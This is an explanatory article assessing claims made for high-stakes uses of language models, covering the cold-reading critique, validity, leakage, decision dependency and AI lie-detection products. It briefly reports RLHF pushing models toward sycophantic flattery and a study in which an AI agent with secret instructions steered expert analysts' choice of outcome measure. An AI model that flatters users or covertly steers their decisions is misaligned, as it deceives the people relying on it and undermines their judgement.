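# High-stakes uses of language models criticised as pseudoscience, and how to assess the claims made for them

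## What critics mean when they call a use of language models pseudoscience

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to follow instructions. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies and researchers have proposed using language models to judge whether a job candidate is honest, turn brain scans into words, stand in for people in opinion surveys, forecast events, diagnose illness and interpret the law. In each case someone would act on the output, and a person could lose a job, a treatment or a lawsuit because of a wrong answer. Critics have called several of these uses pseudoscience, meaning a practice presented as scientific although its claims lack the evidence, or the openness to refutation, that science requires. A few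 critics have also spoken of fraud, a separate accusation that is harder to prove.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in the training text. The penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. To write a reply, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

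A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses and then, commonly, on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top. The raters' tastes therefore shape how the model answers, and if they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will favour confident answers.

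### The comparison with a psychic

That worry about raters is central to Baldur Bjarnason's essay *The LLMentalist Effect*. Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, published it on 4 July 2023, less than four months after the release of GPT-4. He wanted to explain why so many people believed that chatbots were intelligent, and he concluded that many of the proposed uses looked like "borderline fraudulent pseudoscience". He had posted an early version of the argument in a note on 26 May 2023, which said that people rate answers that feel accurate as accurate and that training promotes those answers, so the whole boom might rest on "the accidental automation of a carnival psychic con".

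The con Bjarnason had in mind is cold reading, a set of techniques that performers use to appear to know a lot about a stranger. He divides it into six stages and finds a counterpart to each in the use of a chatbot.

A psychic's audience selects itself, because people who buy tickets mostly believe in psychics already. In Bjarnason's account, the keenest users of chatbots likewise already expect machines to become intelligent. The psychic's audience also knows that "spirits" can be hard to hear, so it excuses mistakes. Chatbot users have heard that the technology is young and that it "hallucinates", which gives them a similar excuse for its errors. The psychic then narrows down the audience by making a remark that sounds specific but suits many people in the room, and waiting for somebody to react. Chatbot users do this narrowing themselves when they type a prompt. Most leave once they have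 an answer, but some continue the conversation.

Those who stay test the performer and find the replies strangely apt. Bjarnason attributes this to subjective validation, the tendency to judge a statement correct because it has personal meaning. The classic demonstration is an experiment that the psychologist Bertram Forer published in 1949. According to SciTechDaily, Forer had students complete a personality survey, ignored their answers, and gave them all the same profile, assembled from an astrology book. On average, the students rated its accuracy 4.26 on a scale from 0 to 5. Psychologists now call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect.

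Psychics use other techniques besides the Forer statement. The "rainbow ruse" credits a person with a trait and its opposite, so that one half must fit. The "vanishing negative" is a question such as "you don't play the piano?", which the psychic can claim as a hit whether the answer is yes or no. In "shotgunning", the psychic makes many guesses and relies on the listener to remember the good ones. The fifth stage is a loop of such statements, each drawing the listener further in, and Bjarnason thinks RLHF has taught chatbots to produce them. He reasons that raters are poorly paid and seldom have the time or knowledge to check facts, so they reward tone and structure. In the last stage, the listener leaves convinced and persuades others.

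From there Bjarnason turns to what people were proposing to do with AI, and lists five proposals that match services psychics have long sold:

- reading minds, by connecting a language model to a brain scanner
- identifying criminals from their facial expressions and gait
- curing illness, with what he calls magical solutions to health problems
- predicting the future
- judging the honesty of potential employees

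The essay found an appreciative readership. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called it "a fantastic analysis" in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*

### Which premises hold

Bjarnason's conclusion rests on two claims, that language models cannot reason and that a user's impression of a chatbot's competence is no evidence of competence. The essay treats them as one argument, but either could be true without the other, and they have held up very differently since 2023.

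In the post announcing the essay, *'The LLMentalist Effect', and other links*, he put the intelligence of chatbots at "about the same as that of a random number generator". He argued that a language model only returns a statistically plausible continuation of a text, and that any reasoning in it would be "completely unexplained". A blogger at Freethought Blogs, in *A psychic's con* (2025), complained that phrases like this one close off a line of enquiry before it has begun. The complaint is fair, because a model could have an ability that nobody has yet explained. Lin identifies the error more exactly, pointing out that next-token prediction describes how developers train a model and does not settle what the finished system can do. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between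 0.00 and 0.44.

A mathematical proof has since settled the matter. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for generations nobody knew whether they could produce an infinite speed at some point. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for some 88 hours, and that OpenAI ran the proof through Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. There is a bitter dispute about how OpenAI came to a method that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed, but it concerns credit and doesn't support the comparison to a random number generator. Subjective validation can't explain the result either, because Lean's check doesn't depend on anyone's impression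 of the proof.

One can still ask whether such a system understands anything the way a person does, but Lin separates that question from competence at a task, which is what matters for a decision tool. Competence has to be shown for each task, and a program can check a proof but not whether a job candidate is honest. The Navier–Stokes result refutes the general premise that models cannot reason, but it doesn't support any of the five uses on Bjarnason's list.

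One premise of the comparison with cold reading is that chatbot answers are "statistically generic". Forer's profile worked because it was true of nearly everyone, and you can easily test for this by giving one person's reading to somebody else and seeing whether it fits as well. A horoscope does, but a chatbot's correction of a fault in one program is useless to anyone with a different program. The comparison is therefore weak for much of what people do with chatbots, and strong where the answer is about the user and nothing can check it. Some people do use language models to tell fortunes, and *Divination by Prompt* (2026) studies this practice on Chinese social media. Many of the users who took a clear position called the readings of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. *Divination by Prompt* attributes this to the Forer effect, confirmation bias, and people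 being more likely to post about a startling hit than about a miss.

The claim about raters is partly right. Training on human feedback (RLHF) pushes models towards sycophancy, or telling users what they would like to hear, and flattery works on people. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that participants thought fictitious predictions about themselves more valid and more personal when the predictions were positive. But this does not show that RLHF "specifically optimises" chatbots for a psychic's tricks. Bjarnason hedges here ("likely", "I think"), and apart from a blog post by Terence Eden on Forer statements in chatbot replies, he offers no count of how often the tricks occur.

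The list of five parallels is the weakest part of the essay's argument. It compares what psychics and AI developers offer, when it should compare how they arrive at it. Meteorologists, for instance, also predict the future. A brain scanner supplies measurements that stage mind readers never had, and software that tries to identify criminals from their faces and gaits need not use a language model. Each of the five has to be judged on its own evidence. Bjarnason also suggests that clever people are especially easy to fool because they are better at rationalising, but he cites no data for this. His suggestion treats any intelligent person's disagreement as a further symptom, which makes it very hard to refute, and that is a common criticism of pseudoscience itself.

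The remaining claim is about people, and Bjarnason later restated it without the comparison to a psychic. In *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*, he argues that individuals can hardly ever find out whether a chatbot helps or harms them by trying it, much as a patient cannot establish that a drug is safe by taking it. This argument does not depend on what models can do, because an excellent system and a useless one may both impress the user.

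Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, showed that a language model can give fluent answers that are badly wrong. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ten papers from viXra, an online archive of physics outside the mainstream, and instructed it to treat them as authoritative. They did this once for gravitational waves and once for the fine-structure constant, a number that governs the strength of electromagnetism. Two physicists then marked the answers for correctness. The ordinary GPT-5.1 received roughly 6 to 10 out of 10, and the altered version received 0 to 2, although its answers were still fluent and detailed. When asked whether the fine-structure constant could be derived from the best way of packing spheres and other shapes, the altered version answered yes, but the physicists considered the match a numerical coincidence. The researchers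 saw no reason why such answers would not convince a layperson, but they did not test this.

### The experiments on saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 ordinary people. Participants were all asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. They were randomly assigned to have access to advice from an AI model or to have none.

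The researchers deliberately chose questions that their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got them right, apart from one about a vehicle in an Italian comedy. In the first experiment, participants could query the model live. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments used its recorded wrong answers. Three of the experiments also paid some participants $0.10 for each correct answer and deducted $0.10 for each wrong one, while declining to answer had no effect on their pay. In the last experiment, participants saw the model's advice without asking for it.

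| Experiment | Participants | Advice | Money at stake | Answers withheld, no AI | Answers withheld, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | on request, live | no | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | on request, recorded | no | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | on request, recorded | no | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | | | yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | on request, recorded | no | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | | | yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | shown automatically | no | 35% | 1% |
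| 4 | | | yes | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%, so some participants must have accepted the model's wrong answer to questions they would have got right on their own. Experiment 2 also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Putting money at stake helped a little. Participants who stood to lose money by a mistake asked for advice less often (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in experiment 2) and got more answers right, but they still withheld far fewer answers than people who had no AI. Access to AI did not weaken the effect of money on withholding in any of the three experiments, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that it would.

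Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to the AI cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was bad. But the participants did not know that. Someone who has found that chatbots usually get film trivia right may reasonably defer to one, then be misled on questions chosen to make the model fail. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test advice that is usually correct, and that they used one kind of question and small sums of money. A doctor with a patient, or an employer with a lawyer, may behave differently.

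The result is, however, direct evidence for the claim about impressions. Confidence rose by a factor of two and a half while accuracy fell by two thirds, so confidence did not indicate whether the tool worked. The experiments also show that the effect can occur without all six of Bjarnason's stages. These participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot rather than seeking one out, and they read a short, fluent answer rather than having a long conversation.

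### Error, overclaim, pseudoscience and fraud

Bjarnason never defines pseudoscience, and people who repeat the charge often use the word for anything from an honest mistake to fraud. Suppose a company sells software that it says detects lies in job interviews with 90% accuracy. If its analysts made an arithmetic mistake and correct the figure when someone points it out, that is an error. If the figure is sound but comes from fifty students playing a game in a laboratory, the statement about job interviews is an overclaim, because it goes beyond the evidence, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The company is practising pseudoscience when it keeps presenting the product as science while explaining away every failed test or never allowing one. Fraud is deliberate deception for gain, and proving it requires showing that the company knew the figure was false, or did not care whether it was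 true, and used it to make the sale.

Philosophers disagree about whether pseudoscience can be defined more sharply. Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that some possible observation must be able to refute a scientific theory. He thought psychoanalysis failed this test because it could explain whatever a patient did. Larry Laudan replied in 1983 that Popper's criterion counts far too much as science. Flat-earthers, for example, make a testable but false claim, so by Popper's criterion they are doing science. Laudan doubted that any single criterion could separate all the sciences from all their imitators, and recommended dropping the word and assessing the evidence for each claim instead. Sven Ove Hansson has defended the word with a three-part definition: the claim concerns a subject that science deals with, it is so unreliable that nobody should trust it, and it belongs to a doctrine whose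 main advocates present it as the most reliable knowledge on the subject. Working scientists seem to manage without a definition. Collins and colleagues describe physicists rejecting fringe papers using judgement acquired through years of contact with other specialists, which is effective but of little help to an outsider.

Hansson's definition is the most useful for language models because it makes the label depend on what people say about a system as well as on how the system performs. A program therefore cannot be pseudoscience by itself. For example, the same lie-detection software, with the same poor results, could appear in a candid research paper or in a pseudoscientific sales brochure.

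By these definitions, Bjarnason's phrase goes further than his essay. He thought the illusion of intelligence was "entirely accidental", because the industry knew too little psychology to see what it had built, and he had "no doubts" that the people behind the five proposals were sincere. Sincere people can practise pseudoscience, as many astrologers do, but they cannot commit fraud in the legal sense if they believe what they say. In *Have I hardened against LLMs?*, Bjarnason (2026) takes a darker view of the industry, writing that the technology "seemingly deliberately" played on human weaknesses, including confirmation bias and the habit of treating machines as persons. This is still a suspicion about design, and a court would want proof of what particular people knew when they made particular claims.

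Researchers have also made a narrower version of the charge, which a test can settle. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* reviews methods that predict human behaviour from a language model's numerical representations of text. It reports that these predictions can be badly wrong outside the conditions in which researchers fitted the methods, and can even reverse a true relationship. It also reports that standard validation techniques miss this fault, and provides a diagnostic to detect it.

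## What evidence a decision tool needs

A test can settle whether a tool works only if people agree beforehand on what it should do. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of an employer whose software predicts well how long an applicant would stay in the job. Managers begin to read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer rejects everyone who gets one. The evidence supports the claim that the software predicts how long people stay, but the employer is now also relying on two unsupported claims: that a low score reveals something about an applicant's character, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment.

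The questions to ask about such a tool have an order, because a good answer to a later one is worth little if the answer to an earlier one is bad. For example, a large trial cannot make up for a score that measures the wrong thing.

### Is the construct defined?

A construct is the property someone wants to measure, such as diligence, honesty or public opinion. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that property and not something else. Psychologists developed the idea because they can't observe a person's true anxiety or intelligence and compare it with a test result. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an indirect check, in which researchers use theory to predict what the construct should go along with (convergent validity) and what it should be distinct from (discriminant validity), then test whether the scores fit the whole pattern. For example, a measure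 of trust fails if it merely rises and falls with income. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, recommend this check to economists who now use AI to turn text and images into data.

Length of employment fails as a measure of diligence because it also depends on working conditions and the availability of other jobs. A more serious failure occurred in American healthcare, where a widely used algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but at the same score Black patients were considerably sicker. Cost was a poor stand-in for need, partly because access to care was unequal, so better predictions of cost would not have helped. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites this as an example of a model that accurately predicted the wrong quantity.

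Developers of language models mostly report progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned terms that specialists dispute, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and an argument that the tasks resembled real ones was enough to count. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. This bears on content validity, which is whether a test covers the whole construct or just the part that is easy to score. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

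These percentages are less certain than their decimals suggest. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement corrected for chance was a moderate 0.52, and the review left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. A test can be valid even if nobody has written down why, so Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far in *The Benchmark Trap* when they conclude from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, to be generally valid for school arithmetic. The mistake is to treat a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

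### Is the ground truth verified or inferred?

Ground truth is the set of independently established correct answers that testers compare a tool's output with. Software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina has good ground truth because the disease is clinically defined, its signs are visible in the photographs, and ophthalmologists can grade the same photographs. For many social predictions, the answers treated as correct are just whatever somebody happened to record.

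Mukundan and colleagues distinguish three faults in such records. A record may be wrong. It may be accurate but measure something other than intended, as when arrest records reflect where the police were looking as well as who broke the law. Or the records may cover only some of the people, as performance ratings do, because employers rate only those they hired. Training a more accurate model on the same records does not correct the second or third fault.

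Benchmarks for language models can have this problem too. RealToxicityPrompts, a common test of toxic language, uses another program, the Perspective API, to score replies. Branford and Kraft describe how that program's output became the accepted standard for toxicity despite its known biases. A language model does well on the test if the program gives its replies low toxicity scores, which doesn't establish whether readers would find them offensive.

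There is also a mathematical limit to what records can reveal. Suppose a region records 1,000 cases of an illness. There may have been 2,000 infections, of which doctors caught half, or 10,000, of which they caught a tenth. In general, let *o* stand for everything observed and *z* for the hidden property. Any proposed link *q*(*z* | *o*) between the two gives a complete model,

p(*o*, *z*) = p(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*),

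and every such model fits the observations equally well, because summing over *z* always gives back p(*o*). More records of the same kind cannot choose between them. It takes a different kind of measurement, such as blood tests on a random sample of the population, or an assumption that somebody is prepared to defend. Software that reproduces recruiters' ratings of honesty is in the same position, since it may have picked up honesty or merely what recruiters like.

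### Is the result stable?

Reliability is the degree to which a tool gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Language models can be unreliable because their word choice is usually partly random, small changes in a prompt's wording can change the answer, and a company can update a model without telling its users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such updates among the threats to a study, because participants in the second half may be using a different tool from those in the first.

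Researchers can choose the model, the prompt and the scoring guide, and Dell and Rambachan warn that different AI measures of one concept can lead to different conclusions. A researcher who tries twenty measures and reports one may have found only the most convenient. Companies also retire old models, after which nobody can repeat the measurement.

Testers often report reliability as the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, and this can flatter a tool badly. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

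κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each approve 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Raters who approve answers at that rate and agree 85% of the time have a kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.17. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. Caban picked the papers to illustrate known failures, so the share is weak evidence about the field as a whole. For scores that decide whether a system goes into use, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

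High reliability does not make a score valid. Some benchmarks test customer-service agents on simulated customers. In one experiment that Caban cites, the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Judges could agree on how to score every one of those conversations and still learn little about how the agent treats real people.

### Does the score predict the outcome that matters?

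Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later real-world result. Mukundan and colleagues cite, as a warning, an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students. Students with access to GPT-4 did better on math practice problems, but once the researchers took it away, they did worse than students who had never had it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely removed this harm. Practice scores would therefore have been the wrong evidence for a claim about learning.

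Many decision tools sort people into two groups, those they flag and those they don't. Three numbers then matter. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone, and the base rate is how common true cases are among the people tested. From these one can work out the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really are cases:

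PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A tool's positive predictive value is the share of the people it flags who are true cases. When the target is rare, nearly everyone tested is not a case, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false alarms than there are true cases to find. A lie-detection tool can therefore keep its sensitivity and specificity and still become useless when it moves from a laboratory, where researchers arranged for many participants to lie, to a workforce with few liars.

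### How past decisions distort the records

Even a correctly recorded outcome can mislead, because someone may have intervened beforehand to change it. Zhang and Coston call this decision dependency. Their main example is a child-welfare hotline, where workers decide which reports about children to investigate. A useful tool would estimate the danger to a child if nobody investigates, but past records include many children whose families were investigated and got help.

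Suppose that workers investigated 80% of the families with a certain history, and that 10% of those investigated had a second report within six months, compared with 50% of those left alone. A model trained on all the records would predict the average, 18%. It would rank these families below another group that workers never investigated, in which 25% had a second report. But if the investigated and uninvestigated families in the first group were otherwise alike, their risk without help was 50%. The model's prediction combines that risk with the effect of the workers' decisions, so a hotline that followed it would drop the cases where help had worked.

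In symbols, let *X* be what the record contains about a family, *T* whether there was an investigation (1 or 0), *Y* the recorded outcome, and *Y*(0) the outcome there would have been without one. The hotline needs E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without an investigation. Training on everybody gives E[*Y* | *X*]. One remedy is to train only on the families that workers left alone, because under certain assumptions

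E[*Y*(0) | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0].

One assumption is that, among families with the same record, the decision to investigate was unrelated to how they would have fared without an investigation. Another is that some families with each kind of record were not investigated. The first assumption is hard to meet. If workers investigate because they hear something alarming in a caller's voice that never reaches the file, the families they leave alone will be safer than the investigated families with the same record, and the repaired model will still understate the danger.

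Zhang and Coston tested whether language models account for the problem when asked to build a risk predictor. The three settings were the hotline, a programme of extra care for patients, and a job-training scheme. In each, the right target was the outcome without the intervention. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of the task, a guide to the data and ten example rows, and asked for code. They wrote seven versions of the request, ranging from no guidance to a full specification, and ran each version 30 times per model and dataset, for a total of 9,240 responses. They tested six of the models in August 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and five newer ones in September, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the share of responses whose code estimated the right quantity.

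| What the request contained | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No guidance | September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain account of how the intervention affects outcomes | August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain account of how the intervention affects outcomes | September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | August | 99% | 100% | 99% |
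| Target, assumption and procedure | September | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models could do the analysis when given a few sentences about the setting, even without statistical notation, but they did not reliably recognise on their own that the question needed it. The high figure for employment may partly reflect memorisation, because the data come from a job-training study that causal inference researchers have discussed for decades. Zhang and Coston renamed the variables and altered the numbers slightly, but some responses still named the source.

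The models' explanations often dealt with the problem better than their code did. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses described the problem but left it in the program. Most of these (63 of 86) included an explicit warning that the predictions did not show the risk without intervention. That is a defensible answer to a vague request if somebody reads the warning, but it may be optimistic to expect that. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study at Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. When told to train only on people without the intervention, the newer models named any assumption behind that step in just 21% of the responses with correct code.

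The experiment has limits. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the responses, although one of the researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with it on the code in 104 of 105 cases from the newer models. Nobody ran the code, and the child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic. Decision dependency is also only one way to pick the wrong target, so a response in the healthcare setting could get full marks and still predict cost instead of need.

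### Does it beat a baseline?

A baseline is the simple method or current practice that a new tool has to beat. A tool's accuracy means little without a baseline to compare it with. For example, most countries are at peace in most years, so a program that always predicts peace will be right nearly every time.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) used civil war prediction as its test case. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models vastly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method that adds up weighted factors to get a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, checked the code and data of the four papers that made this comparison and found errors in all of them. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were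 not substantively better than logistic regression.

The errors were forms of data leakage, which means that information reaches a model in a test that it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan list eight types under three headings:

- **Training and test data are not properly separate.** Researchers may test a model on the data they trained it on, leave duplicates in both sets, or use the full dataset when they fill in missing values or choose which variables to include. One of the civil-war papers filled gaps in the training and test data together, and two others reused a dataset of that kind.
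- **The model uses a variable it should not have.** One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
- **The test cases are not the ones the claim is about.** A study of gene mutations had images from the same patients in both sets, although the claim concerned new patients. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. Information about the future can also slip into a test of forecasting.

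By 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan had found 22 papers from 17 fields that documented leakage, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 studies. The largest entry was in law, where 156 of the 171 papers reviewed had problems. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a later review of cancer biomarkers, still calls leakage a recurring problem. These totals do not give an error rate for science, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found errors, and they are not about today's language models. But they show how easily competent people make this mistake, and Narayanan says he has had several such failures in his own work. Readers could not have caught the civil-war errors from the published papers alone.

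Leakage can happen on a larger scale with language models, because their training text may include the test's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. Bean and colleagues report that models scored significantly lower on new problems that other researchers wrote in the style of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training text. OpenAI helped to pay for FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, but didn't disclose this until it announced its o3 model's results on the test in December 2024. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This doesn't show that it broke the promise, but a buyer should prefer tests whose questions the developer has never seen.

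### Does it hold for new people and places?

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, places and times other than those tested. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that software for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays performed unevenly when it was used at different hospitals. It had apparently been relying on signs in the images of which hospital took them. Randomly splitting one hospital's images into training and test sets would not have exposed this, because both sets would contain the same signs.

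The problem is harder to define for a chatbot, because what a user types next depends on the last reply, the screen design and why the user came. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an average score on benchmark questions doesn't guarantee performance in such conversations unless somebody can explain why the questions represent them. They advise limiting approved use to a specified task, population, language, interface and model version, and testing again when any of these changes. This is demanding when the maker releases a new version every few months. A less demanding rule would have to assume that the new version behaves like the old one, but the results for the August and September models above show how much two generations can differ.

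### Does using it improve decisions?

A tool may predict well and still do no good, because people ignore it, trust it too much or act on it badly. The most direct evidence of whether it helps comes from a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. A well-run trial has internal validity, meaning that the tool caused the result rather than some other difference. Mukundan and colleagues use "internal validity" more broadly, for whether the evidence supports the relationship claimed within the setting studied.

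A trial of AI will understate the effect if people in the comparison group open a chatbot on their phones or get AI-written templates from colleagues. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* collects this and other threats to AI trials and sets out 33 guidelines, including a stricter statistical threshold than usual for new claims (*p* below 0.005 instead of 0.05). Under its reporting template, a sound claim specifies the people and the task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the effect with its margin of uncertainty, what the comparison group had, and how long the study lasted. If a seller's claim cannot be put in that form, it probably goes beyond the evidence. No one has yet tested whether the guidelines improve research.

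Even a good trial supports only a narrow claim. Mukundan and colleagues imagine a trial showing that AI-written summaries save doctors time. It would not show that the summaries kept the clinical meaning, and changing "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" could affect a patient's treatment for years. Likewise, if doctors diagnose better with AI, the improvement comes from the doctors, the model and the working arrangements together. The doctors may have been correcting the model's mistakes, so using the model without them could cause harm.

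| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | This version of the model does this well on these tasks | Whether people who use it do better |
| High agreement between raters or repeated runs | The result is repeatable | Whether it measures the right thing |
| Accuracy on unseen records from the same source | The tool predicts what that source records | What the score means, and what would happen under different decisions |
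| Accuracy at new sites or later dates | The predictions hold there too | Whether acting on them helps |
| Randomised trial | Access to the tool changed this outcome, for these people, over this period | Other outcomes, other users, later versions, and the model working alone |

The evidence a tool needs depends on how bad an error would be, who would suffer it and whether anyone could undo it, so no single level of accuracy is enough for every tool. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to allow only the uses that the evidence supports. If later evidence contradicts the claim made for a tool, they would have the institution stop using the tool and reconsider its past decisions. They would put the burden of proof on the institution, since a rejected applicant has no way to prove that they are diligent.

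### The comparison with human judgement

Few human decision-makers could meet this standard. Employers seldom check whether their interviewers' judgments predict job performance, and two interviewers may well disagree about the same candidate. If a company must validate its software but can keep using unvalidated interviews, the rule favours interviews whether or not they are better, and this will harm some applicants.

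Mukundan and colleagues accept that interviews and work samples need validation too, and write that the useful comparison is between options available in the same setting. This requires measuring the tool and current practice on the same people, against the same outcome, and recording whom the errors of each affect. Such comparisons are still uncommon. Only 32% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline, and a baseline from test questions is weak evidence of how professionals perform at work.

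The outcome must also be independent of the people the tool is compared with. If an employer judges software by how well it matches past interviewers' ratings, the interviewers are right by definition and the software can at best tie with them. Performance on a validated work task would be a fairer test of both.

A mediocre tool can be worth using if a fair comparison shows that it does better than what it replaces. But the comparison supports only the claim that was tested. If software predicts who will stay for a year better than interviewers do, an employer has reason to use it in hiring, provided that staying for a year is a reasonable thing to select for. The employer still has no grounds for telling a rejected applicant that they lack diligence.

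## Judging honesty and character from words and faces

Employers used machines to judge honesty long before AI was available. By the 1970s, according to MIT Technology Review, millions of private-sector workers took regular polygraph tests at their employers' request. A polygraph records signs of stress, such as changes in heart rate and blood pressure, while a person answers questions. Psychologists have criticised it almost since its invention, because many innocent people get nervous under questioning and practised liars can stay calm.

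Bjarnason's list of services that AI developers and psychics both offer included judging the honesty of job candidates and recognising criminals by their faces. Companies now sell software for both tasks.

### What companies claim

PolygrAI Interviewer is a web service for hiring teams and security staff that scores interviews using a person's face, voice and words. AI Directory, a catalogue of AI products, lists plans from free to about $998 a month and a stated accuracy of "slightly above 70%" for signs of stress or deception. The product description in G2's *Polygr Reviews* promises "objective evaluations". TruthOrLie, an app for lawyers, rates a witness's answers on a scale of bars. Bloomberg Government's *AI Can Tell if You’re Lying, App Marketed to Lawyers Contends* reports that the app's maker puts its accuracy in internal tests at "constantly over 70%", which he considers better than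 a lawyer's educated guess.

These figures are modest for advertising, and research makes them plausible for some tasks. A buyer would still need to know who took part in the tests, how the company established who was lying, and how many honest people the software flagged.

Other sellers cite their staff's background or the supposed neutrality of machines. Two of CyberQ's founders spent decades at the CIA. According to The Star's *AI-powered lie detectors can help tell if you’re lying* (2024), they trained its chatbot on hundreds of examples, including police interviews with O.J. Simpson and the congressional testimony of Enron's Jeffrey Skilling. These cases would make a poor test of a language model, because its training data probably includes the outcomes. ISRAEL21c's *An AI lie detector for today’s deepfake world* reports that security agencies use a program called Illuminator to identify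 terror threats and that personnel managers use it in hiring. It adds that AI "is impartial and has no agenda", but an impartial tool can still be inaccurate.

### What 25 years of research found

The sellers' 70% is close to what researchers obtain. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of work on software that classifies written or transcribed statements as true or deceptive. Researchers build these classifiers by collecting statements of both kinds, converting each text into numbers, and fitting a model that separates the two groups. The review covers 289 reports and 6,136 classifiers, and its meta-analysis pools results for 3,653 of those classifiers from 97 datasets. Pooled accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). That figure assumes that half the statements are lies, so guessing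 would score 50%.

Few real settings are so evenly split. When 90% of statements belong to one class, the meta-analysis predicts an accuracy of 83.6%, but a program that always gave the more common answer would score 90%.

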